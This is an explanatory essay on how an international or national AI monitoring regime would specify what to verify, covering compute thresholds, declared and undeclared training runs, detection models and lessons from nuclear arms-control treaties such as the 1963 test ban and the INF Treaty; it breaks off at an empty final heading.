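# What an AI monitoring regime should observe, and how narrow specification eases verification

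## What must a monitoring regime specify?

A monitoring regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of arrangements by which one party checks whether another keeps to agreed or legal limits on building and using AI systems. The parties may be states that have signed a treaty, or a national regulator and the companies it supervises. In both settings, the rules need a specification, which sets out what the checkers will measure, how they will measure it, and what value or event counts as a breach. The checkers could count chips, examine the jobs running in a data centre, or test what a finished model can do.

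### How developers make and use a frontier model

The rules mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Such a model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, thousands or more, wired together in data centres. People in the field call this resource "compute" and measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

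In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and conduct, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Inference is running the trained model, whether for paying customers or for the developer's own engineers.

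The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also describes how, since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger pretraining runs. A monitoring regime has to account for this change, because a rule written around pretraining alone covers a shrinking part of what makes models better.

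### What verification means

Monitoring means gathering information about what a party does, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping the rules. The verifier is the party that checks. The operator is the party whose chips, runs or models are checked, and it may be a company or a state answering for its companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence in the other's compliance, typically by detecting violations. "Greater confidence" is the right standard because no available method gives certainty, and the parties have to decide how much doubt they can accept.

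The field's usual starting point is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020), which grew out of a workshop held a year earlier and had contributors from OpenAI, Google and many universities. AI companies had by then published plenty of ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. The paper proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. It sorted the means of supporting such claims into institutional ones (such as outside audits), software ones (such as audit trails) and hardware ones (such as precise measurement of the compute a project uses). It mainly addressed what companies tell the public about safety, security, fairness and privacy. Later work, including Scher and Thiergart's, addressed the harder problem of verification when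 a rival state has large resources and a motive to cheat.

### From an aim to a check

A political aim must go through several steps before an inspector can use it. An article in the security-policy magazine War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China on large training runs, which is a good example for tracing these steps.

1. Aim. Each government wants warning before the other makes a sudden leap in AI. This is a wish about what governments will know, and no instrument measures it.
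2. Rule. Each state must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. No run of that size may go ahead unless the state has declared it and monitors can follow it.
3. Observable. An observable is something a monitor can measure or inspect. The quantity in the rule is the run's total FLOP, which nobody sees directly, so monitors work from things they can see: how many chips took part, how they were connected, how busy they were, how much data moved between them.
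4. Measuring method. National law obliges laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat compares narrowly defined reports from those records with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something looks wrong it can request managed access, an inspection on terms that protect unrelated secrets.
5. Threshold. The parties pick a number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A run of 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> then creates no duty at all, and a run of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> must be declared.
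6. Breach. The parties agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it.

A specification also has to define what counts as a breach. An undeclared run of twice the threshold is plainly a breach, but other cases are less clear. A developer might stop at 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, wait a month, and continue training the same model for another 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or it might declare a run on time and then lose a week of logs. The specification has to settle such cases in advance, since afterwards each side will interpret them in its own favour. It also has to cover operators that refuse to cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that an agreement can make refusal itself a procedural violation. The verifier then need not prove what the operator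 was withholding.

This modest bargain gives warning and leaves both sides free to keep building, but it depends on both sides wanting it. A government that expects a temporary lead to become permanent has little reason to give its rival notice, and refining the threshold won't change that.

By contrast, a treaty that banned only "dangerous AI" would have an aim almost everyone endorsed, but it wouldn't specify what inspectors should check. Two inspectors could tour the same data centre, read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions, and the treaty would provide no way to decide between them. Scher and Thiergart faced this problem. They suggest that an agreement might ideally restrict dangerous development on the basis of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given system is safe. They judged the field's understanding of AI safety too undeveloped for that, so they worked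 with thresholds on pretraining compute.

Governments sometimes agree on aims and leave the other steps for later. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. They have yet to settle which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough. The understanding may still have diplomatic value, but as it stands neither side could show that the other had broken it.

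A rule that limits training FLOP instead of danger itself relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule is really about. In its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls training compute a useful though imperfect proxy, since the most capable models tend to be the ones trained at the largest scale. A regime can therefore fail in two ways. Its instruments may measure compute incorrectly, or they may measure it correctly while compute becomes a worse guide to danger. Baker and colleagues state that their paper deals with the first problem. They write that even a flawless check that a model took fewer than X operations to train leaves open whether the limit addresses the original concern.

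### What a monitor could look at

Most proposals draw on five kinds of target.

- Chips and sites: the verifier counts AI chips and records where they are and who owns them, for instance to enforce a cap on a country's total computing power.
- Training runs: the verifier measures how much compute went into producing a particular model, as in the declare-and-monitor agreement.
- Workloads: the verifier checks what kind of job a set of chips is running, for instance that a cluster said to serve customers is not training a new model.
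- Shares of compute: the verifier checks how a company divides its computing power between uses such as serving customers, safety research and work on more capable models.
- Model capabilities: the verifier tests what a model can do and compares the result with an agreed ceiling.

A monitoring regime could also cover research, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of research, from whistleblower rewards to automated review of a company's code.

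The first four targets on the list all rest on compute because it is the part of AI development that is easiest to find and count, not because it is itself what people worry about. Baker and colleagues compared the resources that go into large-scale AI by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. High-end AI chips are specialised and have a sizeable physical footprint. Algorithms are fairly specialised but take up almost no space, so a verifier could hardly keep track of them. Electricity has a large footprint, but so many other activities use it that accounting for all of it would intrude on much that is unrelated to AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that the supply of compute is concentrated, with a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

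### Declared and undeclared activity

Whichever target the parties choose, the verifier must check what operators have declared and find what they have left out. This distinction comes from nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency assesses whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete.

Baker and colleagues split each job again, which gives four ways to cheat. In the US-China example, a state could declare a run and lie about what it involved. It could describe the run truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks the agreement. It could use a declared data centre for a run it never mentions. Or it could put the run in a data centre that the verifier does not know exists. A sensible cheat would take the least risky route, so the regime is roughly as good as its weakest check. For example, excellent auditing of declared sites does little if the verifier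 cannot find the hidden ones.

The two jobs also call for different tools. Checking a declaration means working with the operator's own records and machines, for instance by repeating part of a declared computation to see whether the result matches. Looking for undeclared activity relies on satellite images, chip sales records, intelligence work and people willing to talk. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a catalogue by the research group Epoch AI that located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for the largest sites, so a determined government would surely find more. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of a regime to fail as thresholds fall, because a small cluster fits in an ordinary-looking building. The number set at step five therefore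 determines both who has to file a declaration and how small a hidden site the searchers must be able to find.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that the companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask for a pause. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By September, Fortune (2026) put the count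 above 1,300.

The letter set pacing as an aim but left the remaining steps open, which is probably why so many rivals could sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects comments that signatories posted alongside the letter, and these show how widely their views differed. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic to a crisis.

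Others began filling in the steps within weeks. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level arrive. It proposes several different things to regulate, including how a company divides its compute and how capable the models it uses for AI research are. The group calls these imperfect proxies for risk and would rather limit risk directly once assessors can assess it well enough. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would instead start by specifying the thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks.

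The engineers who build verification tools cannot choose for governments what to verify, and they say so. The June 2026 paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a way to show that a data centre ran only the workloads its operator declared, and sets aside the question of which workloads a regulator should allow. The hardware firm Amodo, which is building a pilot system, offers three sample claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*: that certain chips are doing only inference, that a deployed model is the one that passed agreed tests, and that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims should come first. Some of its tools would serve several rules, but others work for only one claim, so a team that guesses wrong may spend years on a device that no agreement needs.

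## Why is a narrower target easier to verify?

Each of Amodo's sample claims concerns particular chips, one model or one training run, and none requires a verifier to judge whether a country's whole AI programme is safe. Narrow claims appeal to negotiators because they produce fewer false alarms, let the operator reveal less, and leave less room to argue about what counts as a breach. Each of these advantages depends on conditions, and some of those conditions do not hold in AI.

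### Fewer sites to suspect

Suppose, for illustration, that exactly one site in a country is breaking a rule. The verifier has a screening method, perhaps one that estimates power use from satellite images, that flags a site breaking the rule 90% of the time and wrongly flags a compliant one 1% of the time. If the rule is so broad that any of 5,000 sites could be breaking it, the method produces about 50 false alarms. If the rule covers only work that needs a very large site, and the country has 100 of those, the method produces about one.

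| Sites that could be in breach | Correct alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 49.99 | about 2% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.99 | about 48% |

The detection method is equally accurate in both rows, and only the number of sites differs. With 5,000 sites, the verifier has to follow up about 50 false alarms to find the one violation, and the inspected state may reasonably wonder whether all those visits are meant to check compliance. To reach 48% with that many sites, the verifier would need a method with a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the rate assumed here.

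If every flagged site gets a second check that has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, the share of correct alarms rises to about 62% for the long list and 99% for the short one. But either check can now miss the guilty site, so the chance of catching it falls from 90% to 81%. Independence is also hard to achieve, since two methods that both rely on power use will make the same mistake about a factory with unusual electricity use.

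The calculation assumes that the violator is on the short list. If half could do the same work at smaller sites, a regime that watches only the large ones catches 45% of all would-be violators. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers learn to spread training over many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a regime has to cover small sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten's warning about falling thresholds then applies, because every small site lengthens the list of suspects.

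Harack and colleagues have a partial answer to the scattering problem. An operator that splits a large run into a thousand small jobs also gives the verifier a thousand chances to find one. If the verifier examines a random 1% of jobs, the chance that it examines none of the thousand is about 1 in 23,000. This works only at data centres the verifier knows about, and only if the verifier can tell from a single job what larger run it belongs to.

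### What the operator has to reveal

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits, yet they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the access inspectors need to assure one state of another's compliance also exposes the inspected state's weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman found the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

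They formalise this trade-off between transparency and security in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that might monitor it. Monitoring must detect arming often enough to deter it, which sets a minimum level of openness. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, however much both states dislike the arms race.

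The condition for the minimum, with *P* as shorthand for the prize from cheating, is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*P* − *k*

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. The attempt costs *k*. *P* is what the cheat gains from success compared with being caught and punished, *S* is the value the deal saves the two sides, and δ discounts the next period. The left side is the reward the cheat stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the attempt is discovered (a successful one becomes public at once), and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

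With illustrative values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, *k* = 0.1 and *S* = 2, monitoring has to catch at least 68% of attempts if the prize is 8, but only 31% if the prize is 5. The monitoring a rule needs therefore depends on how much a cheat could gain, as well as on how visible the cheating is. This is why Coe and Vaynman think a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, under which a secret breach would shift the balance of power more.

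Coe and Vaynman's best illustration of the trade-off is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were still running. Iraq had successfully hidden things in the past, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off between the world wars and in the Cold War, and point out that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of global arming over two centuries. How much of that arming the trade-off caused is a matter of historical judgement.

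A narrow claim helps because it can reduce what the inspector sees. Harack and colleagues think a mechanism that showed compliance and revealed nothing else might face no trade-off. Vaynman's later article, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), calls what such a mechanism needs "demonstrable control". The inspected state must be able to limit what an instrument collects, for instance through a fixed camera resolution or an off switch. It must also have proof that the instrument keeps to the limit, so the verifier may have to show a rival how its equipment works. Researchers on nuclear warheads have developed "information barriers" for this purpose, which remove sensitive design data and pass on as much of the rest as possible.

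Filtering doesn't help when the data needed to show compliance is itself the secret. If a treaty requires a state to disclose where its bases are, an adversary can use the disclosure to target them. AI chips raise the same problem, because a verifier would like to confirm that every chip is at its declared address, while an army that depends on its chips would prefer to keep the addresses secret. Harack and colleagues suggest specialised hardware that would report in detail on what chips are doing while hiding where they are, so the claim to be verified would no longer include location.

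### How closely forbidden activity resembles permitted activity

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the War on the Rocks article behind the earlier US-China example, uses two variables from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military or forbidden uses from its peaceful ones. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and each inspection exposes more unrelated information when integration is high.

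Missile silos are easy to verify because they are large, they stay put, and few civilian buildings resemble them. A fermenter is harder, because the same tank can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. Arms control can still work when only one of these conditions holds. Nuclear fuel plants, for example, look much the same whether their purpose is peaceful or military, but nuclear technology has few uses, so states can admit inspectors without exposing the rest of their armed forces.

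Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in the dead zone, but their forecast concerned limits on military uses of AI, and the scores depend on what a rule covers. Daley places large-scale computing somewhere between the silo and the fermenter. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to tell what it is doing, since it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The records a monitor needs to check a declared run could also show how fast the state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

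Harack and colleagues reach a similar ranking using a different method. They judge that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for an international goal. Rules about the computations in data centres can't be verified today, but they think they would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verifiability for rules on AI-enabled weapons, which are mobile and secret. The ranking is more reliable than the dates, because these are expert judgements about technology that nobody has yet deployed at scale.

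### Fewer arguments about what happened

A precise specification can settle disputes over measurement error as well as those over split runs and lost logs. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the verifier's estimates can be off by 10% either way, and a run is measured at 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If only readings above 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> count as a breach under the specification, this run is not one. Without that threshold, the parties could disagree over whether the reading shows a violation or a measurement error.

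Instruments cannot determine where to draw the line. Daley recalls the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, in which Moscow had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, and neither came from seismology. A compute threshold raises similar questions about how large an undeclared run the regime must be able to catch, with what probability, and how soon.

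Political disputes over verification can continue even when the target is precise. In the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a very large cavity. The physics was sound, but whether a state could do this unnoticed depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Daley expects similar disputes over compute, with some objections exposing real defects and others serving mainly to defeat the agreement. He would have a jointly trusted panel test each proposed evasion against threat models the parties had already accepted. That seems sensible, though a party that wants the agreement to fail can also refuse to trust the panel.

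### Two meanings of "narrow"

People call a rule narrow when the claim to check is small, or when the rule forbids only a small part of what operators do. The two often go together, but a rule can be narrow in one sense and not the other.

An order to switch off every AI chip in a country forbids almost everything, but at a known site a verifier only has to check that the chips are off. The verifier needs no access to anyone's code, because any sign of a running chip is a breach. If a rule instead bans only one kind of training, the verifier has to find out what the chips are computing, on machines that are also doing lawful and possibly secret work.

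In Coe and Vaynman's nuclear example, governments could ban the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, or permit production and ban only turning the material into weapons. The second ban forbids less but is harder to verify. Fissile material comes from a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. Weapons work is small and quick, and it could take place on many military bases and pass for tests of conventional explosives.

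Restrictions on AI research have the same difficulty. A ban on a few lines of work leaves most of the field alone, but the forbidden experiments may look just like the permitted ones, so a verifier may have no single decisive thing to look for. That probably explains why the mechanisms in Scher's catalogue serve such different purposes: finding covert projects, monitoring declared high-risk organisations, checking how declared chips are used, and supporting broad non-proliferation.

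Sweeping bans are not always easier to verify. A total ban makes a breach easy to recognise but more tempting to commit, because a secret cluster gives a bigger advantage when everyone else has switched theirs off. This raises the prize in Coe and Vaynman's inequality, so the regime needs a higher detection rate. A total ban also requires the parties to give up far more, so fewer of them will sign.

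Wide coverage also helps verifiers rule out undeclared clusters, an advantage that a narrow rule gives up. It is hard to prove that no such clusters exist, but Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so verifiers can limit the possible size of a hidden project by counting chips. If a state owns a million AI chips and the verifier can account for 950,000, a hidden project can have at most 50,000, unless the state is also making chips in secret. Each additional chip accounted for lowers that limit. A regime that monitors only the largest training runs does not keep such a count.

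Someone drafting a rule can therefore better judge how hard it will be to check from how much lawful activity would look like a breach on the verifier's instruments than from the size of the ban, which is a poor guide.

### When a narrow answer leaks, or misses the point

A meter that reports once an hour whether a cluster is above or below an agreed limit reveals very little in each reading, but it produces 8,760 readings a year. Daley warns that such a series may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is. Analysts can draw stronger inferences by combining the readings with satellite images, job advertisements, publications and power data. A state also has to consider what a rival with better AI might later extract from the stored readings.

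Daley proposes a design requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring channel should use technical and institutional means to separate the compliance claim from all other information, so that nobody has to rely on an inspector's promise to ignore what they see. The inspected party should be able to check what the channel collected, kept and passed on. Daley would have a technical body test each channel for leaks under repeated queries and in combination with other data, and would limit how long anyone keeps the records. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture whether a full regime could do the same against a hostile state. Cooperative rules also cannot limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

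The article's main argument is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. A state that fears leaks restricts the data it provides. The verifier is then less certain, and domestic opponents of the agreement cite the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of leaks. Better analytical tools don't necessarily help, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden run is also better at extracting secrets from compliance data.

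*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* had reached a related conclusion about satellites, drones and AI in arms control generally, except for technology that lets a state see more from outside without the other side's consent. Such technology makes agreements easier, because a treaty that relies on it exposes nothing that state couldn't already see.

Daley describes the loop but does not measure it, and it will not necessarily escalate. If withholding a little data makes the verifier only a little less certain, the parties may settle after a round or two. The loop escalates only if small restrictions cause large doubts, which is most likely when the claim is broad or the forbidden activity looks like permitted activity.

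A narrow rule can also fail even if everyone follows it, because the quantity it limits is only a proxy for danger. Daley therefore defends training compute as a near-term warning sign and expects any agreement to change what it monitors as the technology changes.

### Whether detection is enough to hold rivals back

Even a clear and leak-proof measurement is useful only if being caught leaves the cheat worse off. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon examine when it does. They model rival states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. First, each state decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. Then, in each round until AGI arrives, every state complies, races openly or cheats in secret. Sytsma and Moon assume that no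 state can directly observe its rival's compliance, and they treat each state as a single decision-maker.

A government that cannot monitor its own AI industry has nothing to show a rival, so it can't credibly promise restraint even if it wants to keep the promise. Restraint may fail simply because one state suspects that the other will never make its industry visible. Whether restraint is feasible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome, which is why RAND suggests that a country might consider helping its rival build oversight capacity.

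Detectability matters most when a state cheats purely to reach AGI first, because only the prospect of detection deters it. A state that expects to suffer from a catastrophe it causes has some reason to hold back anyway.

Detection deters less as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish cheats. Suppose, for illustration, that cheating brings a one-off gain of 10, punishment means a loss of 2 for each remaining month, and the verifier catches half of all cheats. With 24 months left, the expected punishment is 24, which outweighs the gain. A narrower target can raise the chance of detection, but with four months left, even certain detection would mean a loss of only 8, which is less than the gain.

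*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the AGI race, finds that verification stabilizes the rivalry while neither side is close to AGI. Near the end, good information can set off a sprint, because a state that learns its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. The paper proposes an arrangement to share the prize. RAND similarly recommends tying what a state receives after AGI to how it behaved before, and wants governments to develop the instruments for this early, while the threat of punishment can still back them up.

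*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause the development of more capable AI, with one six months ahead of the other, while computing power keeps doubling every six months. As the stock of chips grows, a follower who cheats could reach the frozen frontier sooner, in 12 months at the start of the pause but in 5.74 months two years later. The other side then has less time to respond, so deterrence takes more monitoring. Cooperation is sustainable until month 18.9, when the monitoring starts to cost more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

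If narrowing the target did halve the cost, it would add about 13 months. The same model also gives a reason for a wider rule. In that model, time runs out because the agreement freezes capabilities but lets chip stocks grow, so limiting chips as well would make it run out more slowly, though there would be more to inspect.

Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the dates rest on assumed national payoffs and reflect only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman made the opposite simplification, assuming that inspection costs no money but reveals secrets. A real regime would have both drawbacks, so cooperation would probably end before month 18.9.

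## What do arms control treaties show about choosing what to count?

Gan's dates and RAND's incentives come from models, but arms control has a historical record. Since the early 1960s, governments have repeatedly had to choose something countable to stand in for what they feared. The record mostly supports the view that more precisely defined targets are easier to verify. But negotiators often chose targets for reasons that had little to do with verification, and much of what people feared continued outside the treaties' limits.

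### The 1963 test ban

Supporters of a complete ban on nuclear tests hoped it would slow the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States could detect explosions in the air or the ocean from outside Soviet borders. But it believed that underground tests below five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT) could escape notice, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* (March 1963). The United States therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil.

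The dispute over three inspections or seven followed much longer haggling. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, Washington suggested 20 in 1960 and Moscow countered with three. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in spies, and later offered two or three. The Crimson thought advances in seismology had already made the American demand look unwarranted, so the obstacle was at least partly political.

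The negotiators resolved the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts that in July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his acceptance of inspections but also stopped insisting on a complete ban. The two sides then banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's tests from a distance without on-site inspections. The Moscow talks took only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

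The treaty did not cover underground testing. The negotiators had banned only the kinds of tests their instruments could already detect, and the weapons laboratories continued testing underground. The National Security Archive calls the end of superpower tests in the atmosphere a significant success for public health, but it also holds that the treaty helped both sides develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

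### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how that number was chosen. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, Secretary of State Kissinger learned that the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150, and he raised the figure before the Soviets had replied. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits, so the United States most likely chose 150 because it interfered least with its weapons plans. The limit took effect only in 1976. Until then, the United States tested prototypes at two to seven times the limit and assumed the Soviet Union was doing the same.

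Seismologists could easily detect an explosion that large, but it was harder to tell 140 kilotons from 160. They measured the amplitude of the first seismic waves to arrive, turned it into a magnitude *M*, and solved this equation for the yield *q*:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

*A* and *B* are constants fitted to past explosions of known size. The bias correction accounts for differences in the rock under test sites. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it more readily, so a Soviet test looks bigger than an American one of the same yield. The Americans had run into this problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

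They nevertheless at first read Soviet tests as well over the limit. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel conceded the need for a bias correction but recommended only about half the value the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet yields. Because the scale is logarithmic, half a correction leaves a large error. If Kazakhstan had differed from Nevada as much as Alaska did, a lawful 150-kiloton test would still have read as about 290 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, the readings are consistent with full compliance. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, had already traced the charges to this neglect of geology.

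Officials also misused the random error. The US government put the uncertainty of its yield estimates at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1-in-40 chance of reading 150 or lower, and about the same chance of reading above 600. A country that cheated couldn't choose which way the error would go. Combining *Z* independent methods that each have an uncertainty factor *K* gives a combined factor of *K*<sup>1/√*Z*</sup>, so two methods would have reduced a factor of 2 to 1.6, and three would have reduced it to 1.5. The government never formally adopted this approach.

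The Nixon and Ford administrations had judged the same factor-of-two uncertainty acceptable. They reasoned that a single undetected test above the limit would gain the Soviets little and that a series of them would be detected. In the 1980s, the government became less willing to accept that uncertainty.

The drafters had anticipated much of this. They allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year (known as the "whoops" clause) and required each side to share yield data from two tests at each distinct site so the other could calibrate its instruments. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the United States put off, and the two sides did not share the data until June 1988.

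That August and September, the two countries ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The stated purpose was to make it easier to agree on verification (Reagan Library, 1988). The Americans favoured CORRTEX, a technique in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it. Getting that distance wrong by one metre changes the result by about 50 kilotons. In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismometers, a kind of instrument Washington had dismissed as unreliable, measured it at 140 kilotons. Neither government treated the test as a violation.

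van der Vink and Paine think that the real dispute was over whether to stop testing at all. CORRTEX needs preparation at a known site, so it can't find secret tests, and a former Pentagon official said that opponents of a full ban saw this as a virtue. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and the paper plainly favours a full ban, so its account of motives needs some caution. On the technical point it has good support: in 1988 Congress's own technology office found CORRTEX not significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. The Senate consented to ratification in 1990, by which time the two countries had carried out about 500 underground explosions under the unratified treaty.

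### Telling the SS-25 from the SS-20

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. When the limit is zero, a single banned missile is a breach, so inspectors don't need an accurate total, but they do have to recognise the missile. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres and which the Soviet Union planned to base at some former SS-20 sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters. Inspectors at the factory gate in Votkinsk had to distinguish them largely by the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, and negotiators had to agree on sensors and imaging devices that could confirm which missile was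 leaving.

Inspectors at the bases needed another way to tell what was inside a sealed canister. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the two gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both missiles at Soviet bases, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. On later visits, inspectors measured only the outside of each canister. If the reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed; otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened. This was probably worth having, because an SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might have passed the neutron test.

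This narrow question protected secrets because the inspectors learned whether a canister held one warhead or three, but very little about how the warheads worked. According to the Sandia abstract *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, no other verification provision in the treaty dealt with the nuclear components.

By the end of May 1991, both countries had eliminated every missile they had declared. Inspection rights ran for another ten years. After they lapsed, the United States raised concerns about Russian violations, beginning no later than 2013, and it left the treaty in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty*.

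### Counting warheads nobody can see

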